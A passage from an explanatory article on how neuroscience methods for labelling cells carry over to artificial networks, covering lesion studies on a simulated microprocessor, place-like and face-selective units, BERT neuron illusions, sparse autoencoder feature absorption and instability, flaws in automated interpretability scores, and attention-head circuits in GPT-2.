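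To test the role claim, researchers would have to change the activity of the Aniston cells alone and see whether memories of Aniston changed. But current through a clinical electrode affects many neurons at once, and cells for the same concept don't appear to sit together. The same wire picked up the cell for Vladimir Putin and one for the Taj Mahal, so current at that spot would probably drive both. Silencing a single cell would not help either, since thousands may serve the same function.

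In mice, researchers can avoid these problems by using light to control cells. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box. When they later activated those cells with light in a different box, the mice froze. This makes it plausible that activating a scattered group of hippocampal cells can bring back a particular memory. But the researchers chose the cells by when they were active and didn't know what each one responded to. Using the same method in people would also require altering their neurons to respond to light.

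## The same methods tried on chips and artificial networks

Nobody knows for certain what a place cell or a mirror neuron is for, so a wrong label can survive for decades. Researchers can test the methods of neuroscience on a device whose workings engineers already understand, and check whether the resulting labels are right. They can also apply the methods to something that can't have the function in question, such as an untrained network. If they find the usual evidence for the label there too, that evidence is too weak to support it.

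### A Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Three video games run on the simulated chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, served as its behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so Jonas and Kording tested only whether each one started.

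They then removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. The remaining 385, about one in nine of the total, mattered for only one or two of the games. Removing some of these stopped only Donkey Kong.

This is about as well controlled as a lesion study can be. Each lesion destroyed exactly one component, two other games served as controls, and the chip is deterministic, so the result would be the same every time. But "Donkey Kong transistor" is still the wrong label, and Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". Each transistor belongs to a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding two binary digits, and the chip uses that circuit whenever a program requires it. If Donkey Kong requires it while starting up and the other two games don't, removing the transistor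 stops only Donkey Kong of the three. It would also stop any untested game that requires the circuit.

With only three games, this is likely to happen often. Suppose 30% of all the games written for the chip need a certain transistor. If an experimenter picks three games at random, the chance that exactly one needs it is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44%. The chance is 34% that none does and 22% that two or three do. Even for a transistor that hundreds of games need, the most likely result is therefore that only one of the three games appears to need it.

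Testing more games would disprove the exclusivity claim, but it wouldn't produce the right label. Even if Donkey Kong were the only game that needed the transistor, the transistor would still be part of an adder. The lesion shows that the part matters for a behaviour, but not what operation it performs, which is what the label should name. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have isolated a single function, for example by making the processor do the same sum at every step.

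Jonas and Kording also recorded the chip's transistors, counting each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of these, and know from the chip's design that none is directly related to pixel brightness. The tuning probably arose because the picture and the transistors' activity both changed from one stage of the game to the next. So the transistors' activity did track brightness in these games, but it would have been false to claim on that basis that their role was to signal it.

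Some methods gave partly correct answers. One method infers that one part of the chip influences another if the first part's past activity helps predict the second's future activity. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Brains differ from this chip in ways that matter here. Nearly half the transistors were necessary for everything, whereas a brain can usually lose a cell without any visible effect. A processor is also built to run any program, so the features specific to Donkey Kong are in the program, not the chip. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that parts of the brain may be more specialised, although they suspect that some of the apparent specialisation is an illusion. Their study shows that a perfectly repeatable lesion result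 can produce a false label, but not how often this has happened in neuroscience.

Silencing a face patch made monkeys worse at finding faces, but not bodies or objects. This experiment has the same form as the one with three video games, with three tasks and one impairment. It is better evidence because the three searches differed in little except what the monkey was looking for, while the games differ in nearly everything. Researchers could also predict from earlier recordings which search would get worse.

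### Place cells in a network that has never navigated

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for spatial cells in artificial networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. They built a virtual laboratory with a square floor. A simulated animal could stand at 289 points on the floor and look in 24 directions, which gave 6,936 views. They fed each view to the networks separately, so the networks had no information about how the animal had moved.

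Luo and colleagues then treated every unit in a network as though it were a neuron in a rat, and applied published criteria for place cells, head-direction cells (which fire when the animal faces a certain way) and border cells (which fire near a wall). Many units qualified, and most met the criteria for more than one type, often place and direction. They also found such units in untrained networks, whose connections still had their random starting strengths.

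When the animal takes a small step, its view changes slightly, so the output of almost any unit that processes the view also changes slightly. Across the whole floor, this produces smooth patches of high and low activity, some of which look like place fields.

The second half of the study tested whether these units matter. The researchers used 30% of the locations to fit a formula that estimated the animal's location from a weighted sum of the units' activity, then tested it on the other locations. It worked well, and it beat guessing even with untrained networks. When they left out the most place-like units and fitted a new formula to the rest, the estimates hardly got worse, and no more so than when they left out the same number of units at random. Leaving out the units with the largest weights in the formula increased the error more.

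Luo and colleagues conclude that the place-like units are superfluous, which goes a little too far. They fitted a new formula after every removal, whereas silencing cells in a rat leaves the rest of its brain connected as before. Their result shows that the other units also carry information about location, but not that a system that already relies on the place-like units could work without them.

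In the three reviews that eLife published with the paper, the reviewers gave good reasons not to draw direct conclusions about rodents from it. One pointed out that rodents' spatial cells keep firing by location in the dark. The units in these networks couldn't, since every view would be the same black picture. Another noted that most of the units depended on direction as well as place, so they probably responded to particular views, such as a wall seen from a certain angle. Place units that responded regardless of direction were a small minority in the networks, but many cells in the rat hippocampus respond this way. The same reviewer objected that estimating a location is not navigating, and that the paper left out causal experiments, such as the one in which activating a few place cells made mice lick in the wrong part of a corridor.

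Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null model, a baseline for what to expect from a system with no special machinery for space, and not a model of the brain. The study is useful as that baseline. Meeting the usual criteria in one well-lit room is weak evidence that a cell belongs to a navigation system, because units in a random network can meet them too. But showing that rodents' cells do no more than those units would require measuring them against the baseline, and the cells whose firing patterns persist in the dark already exceed it.

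One reviewer also asked about grid cells, which fire at many regularly spaced points. The study had not examined them. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in several networks, including a small one that only classified images.

### Face units without any training on faces as a category

With faces, the untrained control gives a different result. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) studied eight self-supervised networks, which learn from photographs without labels. Roughly, they learn to represent a picture in a way that stays the same when its superficial details change. The training never identifies faces as a category.

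The researchers looked for units that responded more to faces than to either objects or scenes in one set of pictures. They then tested these units on two other sets, one in colour on white backgrounds and one in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. In the final stage of every network, the preference for faces carried over to the new pictures. About 3.6% of the units there were face-selective, and a similar search found that 3.2% were scene-selective. In earlier stages, and in an untrained network, some units passed the first test but their preference did not carry over.

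A researcher who used only the first set of pictures would have reported face units in an untrained network. Previous studies disagree about whether untrained networks contain such units, perhaps partly because some tested them more strictly than others. Luo and colleagues had no equivalent of the second and third picture sets. A similar check would be to change the virtual room's decor and see whether their place units still qualified.

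Janini and Cichy also compared the units with the brains of 32 people, using 40 kinds of picture that included animals, face-like objects, and round and angular things. Across the 40 kinds, the average response of the face units correlated at 0.73 with that of the fusiform face area. The correlation was 0.93 between the scene units and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. These figures fell to 0.59 and 0.83 when the preferred category was excluded, so the similarity extended beyond the preferred categories. For example, the face area and the face units both preferred curved objects to angular ones. A system can therefore develop much of the face area's pattern of responses without any goal specific to faces, but this does not show whether the brain did so.

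The match between network units and brain regions looks weaker when responses are compared picture by picture. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) examined 35 networks and, like Janini and Cichy, found robust selective units only in trained ones. It then compared the units with nine human brain regions on their responses to 515 photographs. The median correlation was 0.71 between one person's region and another's, and 0.56 between the networks' units and the human regions. The units did not reproduce some reliable features of the human responses. For instance, the fusiform face area responds about equally to human and animal faces, and the parahippocampal place area responds less to scenes that contain people. Janini and Cichy had averaged over roughly 130 pictures of each kind, which would hide many such mismatches.

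Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from scratch to predict fMRI responses to photographs in four brain regions, without labels for what the photographs showed. They then tested the trained networks on other photographs in which every pixel was labelled, and checked which labels best matched the parts of the picture that drove the response. The best match for the fusiform face area was "heads", and for a region associated with written words it was "signboards".

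Khosla and Wehbe then trained the networks again without any pictures of the region's preferred category. The selectivity mostly survived, so a network could come to prefer faces without having seen one in training. They infer that these regions respond to general visual patterns that happen to be typical of their preferred category. Their inference agrees with the recordings in which the responses of monkeys' face cells to non-face objects predicted how strongly the cells preferred real faces.

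However, although the networks were trained without faces, they were trained to reproduce the brain responses of people who had seen faces all their lives. The experiment shows that the face area's responses to other things contain enough information to predict its preference for faces, but it can't show that a person who had never seen a face would develop a face area.

### Whether selective units matter more

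All this concerns what units respond to. A separate dispute is about whether the selective ones do more of the work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three networks that sort pictures into classes. They measured each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that drives it most and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 3 for everything else scores 6/12, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 means that it responds to only one.

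They then ablated each unit by fixing its output at zero and measured how much worse the network did. If selective units matter more, ablating units with higher selectivity scores should do more damage. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between score and damage was only 0.095. In networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that effect came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs, ablating selective units was again no more harmful than ablating others.

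One reply was about how to measure damage. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each class and found that a few units dominated the accuracy of particular classes. Overall accuracy can hide this effect. If a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes and can no longer recognize any pictures from one class, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. But with ten classes the loss could reach ten points, so this doesn't readily explain the negative correlation for the small photographs.

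The effect of ablating selective units also depends on what they are selective for. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had tested selectivity for whole classes and not for simpler features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes work in which Ukita found that ablating units strongly tuned to edge orientation did more harm than ablating weakly tuned ones. A unit for vertical edges would score low on the index above, because nearly every class of picture contains vertical edges.

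Ablating one unit at a time can also miss a function that many units share. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) removed category-selective units from self-supervised networks, which caused selective recognition deficits that differed by category. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a similar test, which suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in a model's visual part, and concludes that the model needs these units to perceive faces. Increasing the activity of a category-selective region also biased the model towards that category, whatever picture it was processing. So a group of selective units can be essential for its category even if a single unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance to the network overall.

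Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, cite his work with Dipani alongside Morcos's as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to importance for a task. But the lesion test in Dipani and Ratan Murty's conference abstract found that the selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting responses in the human brain. Even so, a network could still need those units to recognise faces. Prince and colleagues reported that selective units alone could predict responses in the corresponding human regions, so the two groups disagree about how good such a prediction has to be, or about how to make it.

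In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that ablation can show whether a trained network depends on a selective unit, but not whether the network had to develop selective units at all. They therefore trained networks with a penalty for class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, that it sometimes made them perform worse, and that reducing it helped them cope with corrupted images. A trained network may thus depend on its selective units even though it could have done the same job without them if trained differently.

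## Language-model neurons and features read on new text

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates these numbers, and the last layer uses them to predict a missing word or the next one. A neuron is a unit that produces one of the numbers, and its activation is that number's value at a given token. Researchers can read every activation exactly, on as much text as they like, so they avoid the worst limits of recording from a patient for half an hour. They usually choose a neuron's label from very little of this data, although using more of it should make the labels much safer than those for brain cells.

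### How a unit gets its description

Researchers run the model on a large body of text, pick out the passages that activate a unit most, and look for what those passages have in common. If the top ten all mention dogs, the label is "dogs". A model has too many units for people to label by hand, so in 2023 researchers at OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 write the descriptions.

GPT-4 also tested the descriptions, using a method called simulation. The model reads a description and some passages, then predicts the unit's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Two cheaper tests soon followed. In detection, a language model reads the description and predicts which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description.

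A unit that fires on 0.4% of tokens will fire about 4,000 times in a million tokens. The top ten passages show only ten of the strongest cases, so a description can fit them perfectly and be wrong about most of the rest. The passages that don't activate the unit are usually a random sample, so they are easy to tell apart from those that do. If a unit responds to all pets, the label "dogs" will still do well, because random text rarely mentions cats. The tests are therefore better at checking the response claim than the exclusivity claim, and they don't check the role claim at all. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Position* that a good description predicts when a feature is active on held-out text but does not confirm what the feature does in the model.

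Measures of selectivity also depend on what researchers choose to test, as they do for brain cells. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, studied a network that makes predictions from tables of hospital data. They define a neuron's selectivity for a diagnosis as its association with that diagnosis divided by the sum of its associations with all the listed diagnoses. A neuron equally associated with every diagnosis would score 4.2% on their list of 24 broad categories and 0.3% on their list of 354 narrow ones. The neurons they found accordingly fell into two clusters, with higher selectivity for the broad categories.

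### Neuron 221

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can summarise a sentence as 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in its final layer. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggested a label like "song titles".

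The researchers then ran the same model on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia. The sentences that activated neuron 221 most now began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940 and talks about a new football stadium. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described somebody pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were a neuron's top ten or a random ten. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets.

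Random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 neurons, did as well as individual neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists of sentences for these directions. A clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Treating the 768 numbers as coordinates makes each sentence a point in space, with similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest out will differ from one dataset to another. The annotators contributed too, since some found patterns almost three times as often as others.

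The paper distinguishes three ways in which a model could represent a concept such as mathematics. With a global concept direction, moving along the direction from any starting point leads to more mathematical sentences. With a dataset-level direction, it does so only within the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of mathematical sentences without such a direction. The top ten sentences can look the same in all three cases, but only a global direction justifies a label that doesn't mention the dataset.

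To see how common global directions are, the researchers sorted the sentences into five bands by how strongly each activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did in all four datasets. Chance would produce a trend in all four far less often than that, so BERT does have some global directions. Most of the trends, though, did not appear in every dataset, much as a place cell may fire in a different location when the animal is in another room.

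Some artificial neurons passed a more demanding test. Also in 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described neurons in CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. One neuron, which they compared to the Halle Berry cell, responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". As with that cell, the pictures shared no visual feature that could explain the response. But the neuron also responded to spiders, so it was not specific to Spider-Man.

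### Why features were expected to deserve labels

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), early work on artificial networks followed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, in which the single neuron is the basic unit of function. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. So did attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

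The most popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing a direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three things, A, B and C, with the directions (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). The first neuron's activation rises for both A and B, and the second neuron's for both B and C, so both neurons are polysemantic. But you can tell which of the three is present by reading both neurons together. This works only if few things are present at once, because A and C add up to (0.5, 0.87), which is the same as B.

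If superposition is correct, researchers should label directions and not neurons. They call such a direction a feature, and the usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations at one token, which has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The encoder multiplies h by a table of weights, W_enc, and adds constants, b_enc. The function σ then sets negative results to zero. This gives z, a much longer list, often with 16,384 entries or more, in which each entry is the strength of one feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by that feature's strength and adds up the results. The output,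 ĥ, should be close to h.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a constant, λ, that sets how heavily training penalises activity. Training usually also holds each feature's direction at length 1. Otherwise, it could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features at each token.

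People expected features to suit labels better than neurons do because of the penalty. Training doesn't require a language model's neurons to respond to only one kind of thing, but an autoencoder has to describe each token with few features, so it does best if each feature captures something that recurs as a unit. Some researchers also hoped that the dictionary would be a complete and unique list of a model's basic concepts. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that many features respond to a narrower range of things than neurons do, and that changing some of them changes what the model writes. They also stress that superposition remains a hypothesis, since neurons can become polysemantic even in a network with enough neurons for everything it represents.

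### A feature for S that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested features against a known answer, the first letter of a word. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it fires on, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word.

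A different feature, which fired on variants of the word "short", supplied the first-letter information instead. The "starts with S" component of its direction was about a fifth as large as the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount. When Chanin and colleagues ablated this feature, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter. Ablating it had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. They call this pattern "feature absorption".

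The sparsity penalty explains why absorption happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. On the word "short", the activation is their sum, which has length √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder can reconstruct it perfectly with two features, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or with one feature pointing along the sum, for a penalty of 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the combined feature is never wrong, and training favours it. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy example with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only together with another.

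Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. Larger and sparser autoencoders had more of it, so scaling up does not seem to solve the problem. No autoencoder matched a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples.

The earlier experiments on brain cells mostly undermined the claim that a cell responds only to X. Absorption undermines the claim that a feature responds to X at all times, because the feature fails to fire for some instances of X. The Aniston cell failed in a similar way when it stayed silent at pictures that included Brad Pitt. This failure is easy to miss in a language model, because a list of top passages contains only cases in which the feature fired. It could also be dangerous, because an alarm based on a feature labelled "deception" could miss some instances of deception.

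### Dictionaries that differ

If features were the model's own basic concepts, every good autoencoder should find the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes. Larger dictionaries contained features with information the small ones had missed, but these larger dictionaries' features were often not basic. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions, it broke many of them down into combinations of other directions. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which a feature for Einstein split into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

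Dictionaries of the same size also differ if training starts from different random weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if some feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but that share levelled off at about 8%.

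The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. From the description alone, GPT-5 correctly classified a feature as stable or unstable 88% of the time.

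Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in another dictionary, but the subspace they covered, meaning all the points that can be reached by combining their directions, did. Suppose one dictionary has three features at right angles, and another has a feature that mixes the three equally. The mixed feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of the three, so it counts as missing from the first dictionary, although the three together can reproduce it exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one dictionary's unstable features accounted for another dictionary's unstable features almost as well as for its own. The model's activations apparently have a consistent structure in this subspace, which each autoencoder divides up differently.

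An unstable feature can therefore be correctly labelled as responding to X even if the model has no unit for X. A population code in the brain presents a similar problem.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found ways to make dictionaries more stable. Autoencoders trained with the original sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but they explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK ones. The researchers avoided most of this loss by pooling features from several dictionaries, keeping those that recurred most and briefly retraining them. The pooled dictionary did about as well as an ordinary one on standard tests.

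### Good scores in a model that has learned nothing

Researchers had found place-like units in image networks with random weights, which showed that the usual criteria for place cells were too easy to meet. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used random weights to run the same kind of check on descriptions of features in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and used the fuzzing test to score the descriptions.

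In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random list of numbers each time a token appeared, so that even repeated words looked different, and scores fell close to chance.

The control suggests why the random models scored so well. A random network still receives the same input every time the word "Tuesday" appears, so a feature can fire on that word without the network having learned anything about it. The label "fires on Tuesday" would be correct and the high score justified, but the score can't show that training produced the feature or that the model uses it.

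Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models covered a wider range in later layers, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract than particular words. The researchers say their results don't show that autoencoders fail to find meaningful features in trained models. Two earlier comparisons, one using single-layer models and the other using models of board games, had also favoured trained networks, and Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap in their smallest models.

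Stability across random seeds distinguishes trained models from randomly weighted ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the descriptions could still score highly.

### What the scores measure

A description's score also depends on how researchers build the test. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores many fuzzing tests. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that 91% of the activating passages for 500 features had their strongest activation exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the description. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but a rule based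 only on the number of marks, which depended less on the reconstruction, was 96.9% accurate.

OpenAI's original simulation test allowed a different shortcut, because its files list the most activating passages first. Predicting activity on the first five passages and none on the others gave a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

The language models do not seem to have relied on the middle-token rule, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also built a fairer test by cutting passages at random points. On this test, a commercial model, Jev, reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled among the features. The descriptions therefore contain information about when features fire, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about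 11% of the variation in activation.

A feature's score can also change when the text does. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features in two language models. For simulation scores, the share was 0.03 in one model and 0.16 in the other when they switched between four collections of text, and around zero when they drew new examples from the same collection. Rewording the descriptions affected the scores much less, with shares of 0.86 and 0.93.

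Some features may be specific to one kind of text, so a feature that scores well on Wikipedia and badly on computer code isn't necessarily mislabelled. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two collections of general web text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one overlapped with the ten best on the other slightly less than expected by chance. This wasn't visible in the average scores, which stayed fairly steady while individual features moved up and down. An average can therefore be informative about a dictionary even when a single feature's score is little evidence about its label. It is less useful for comparing dictionaries, because the choice of text, examples, describing model and wording affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did.

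### Replies and newer methods

Defenders of sparse autoencoders mostly accept these results and make a narrower claim. Leask and colleagues say that autoencoders may still be useful tools even if they don't find a unique set of units, and suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. The record on practical tasks is mixed, and van der Ben and colleagues cite two studies in which autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods. Barez and colleagues recommend autoencoders for exploring what a model represents, and say that methods trained on labelled examples may be more reliable when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. A failed search is also weak evidence that a concept is absent because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, dictionary size, penalty or text.

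Several recent methods describe a feature using its whole range of activations instead of only the strongest. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bands by how strongly they activate a feature, with a separate band for those that don't activate it. A language model sees samples from every band and writes a description. The model then uses the description to predict which band each of 50 documents came from. A label that fits only the strongest examples should do badly on this test.

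*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also samples weaker activations, and adds harder negative examples, in which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction fires. These serve the same purpose as showing other actors from *Friends* to the patient with the Aniston cell. The test passages come from different articles than those used to write the description, and two language models test each other's descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, likewise treats a description as a hypothesis to test on new positive examples and hard negatives. It adds that the right controls depend on the claim. For example, a feature for a grammatical construction should still fire when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not.

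Better descriptions can't fix a badly divided dictionary. *DECODE* (2026) presents a tool for telling whether the description or the feature is at fault, and notes that features with arbitrary exceptions look fine when researchers evaluate them one at a time. Barez and colleagues describe a more drastic remedy. They retrain the language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the features' directions nearly at right angles to each other. Each activation then has only one description in terms of features, but researchers are no longer studying the original model.

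Other groups work without a dictionary and train a language model to explain activations in words, usually starting from a copy of the model under study. Barez and colleagues report that such a copy tends to do better than a different model, which suggests that a model already contains some of what it needs to interpret its own activations. But they also cite a 2026 study in which tools of this kind helped AI agents predict a model's behaviour no better than reading its transcripts did. Another study found that the standard tests for these explainers can be solved without access to the model's activations.

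## Attention heads tested on new prompts and tasks

Researchers label neurons and features mainly by what activates them. An attention head moves information from some positions in a text to others, so its label usually describes what it does, as in "name mover head". Researchers can test this claim about the head's role directly by changing the head's output and measuring how the model's predictions change. They can't do this as cleanly or as often with a chosen brain cell. However, many head labels come from experiments on a single kind of prompt, so they may not hold for other kinds.

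### What a head computes

Every head adds something to the list of numbers that represents each token. It first multiplies the list by three tables of weights to get three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query specifies what to look for from the token's position, the key describes what that position contains, and the value is the information the head can copy from it.

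To calculate its output at position i, the head compares the query there with the key at every position j up to and including i:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here q_i · k_j multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, d is the length of the lists (64 in GPT-2 small), and m runs over the same positions as j. The results are weights that add up to 1. If the scores inside the exponentials are 2, 0 and 0 for three positions, the weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%. The head then averages the values using these weights and multiplies the average by a fourth table, W_O:

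output_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j

Researchers say that a head "attends" to the positions with large weights. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, while the values and W_O determine what effect this has. Two heads can attend to the same name, with one making the model more likely to write that name and the other making it less likely.

### How heads get their names

A head's attention pattern is the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers call a head a "previous token head" if it attends from each token to the one before it, but this pattern doesn't show how the head affects the output.

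Ablation tests whether the model's prediction depends on the head by removing the head's output. Setting the output to zero can disturb later parts of the model that rely on its usual average, so researchers often replace it with its average over some reference prompts (mean ablation). Activation patching is a more selective test that uses two prompts differing in one respect, such as the names in them. The researcher runs the model on both and copies the head's output from one run into the other. If the prediction changes, the head's output carries information about that difference and the model uses it. Path patching restricts the change to one route, for example from one head directly to another.

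Hu and colleagues point out that the result depends on which prompts researchers compare and how they measure the effect. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual procedure, in which researchers pick some tasks, find the heads that matter for them, and name the heads after the tasks or the behaviour they saw. The criteria can also be lenient. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) calls a head a "lexical task head" for a style of prompt if its output translates into words for the task on at least 10% of those prompts.

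### The circuit for "John gave a drink to"

The best-known set of head labels comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

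They measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. For comparison, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, which leave no right answer. They then replaced heads' outputs on the original sentences with their outputs on these, starting with the heads that affect the prediction directly and working back to the earlier heads those depend on. The resulting circuit, a set of connected components that carries out a task, has 26 heads in seven classes.

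| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | At "went", records that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals the repetition |
| Induction | At the second "John", attends to "went" and signals the same thing |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
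| Name mover | At the final "to", attends to "Mary" and raises her logit |
| Negative name mover | At the final "to", attends to names and lowers their logits |
| Backup name mover | Does the name movers' work if someone ablates them |

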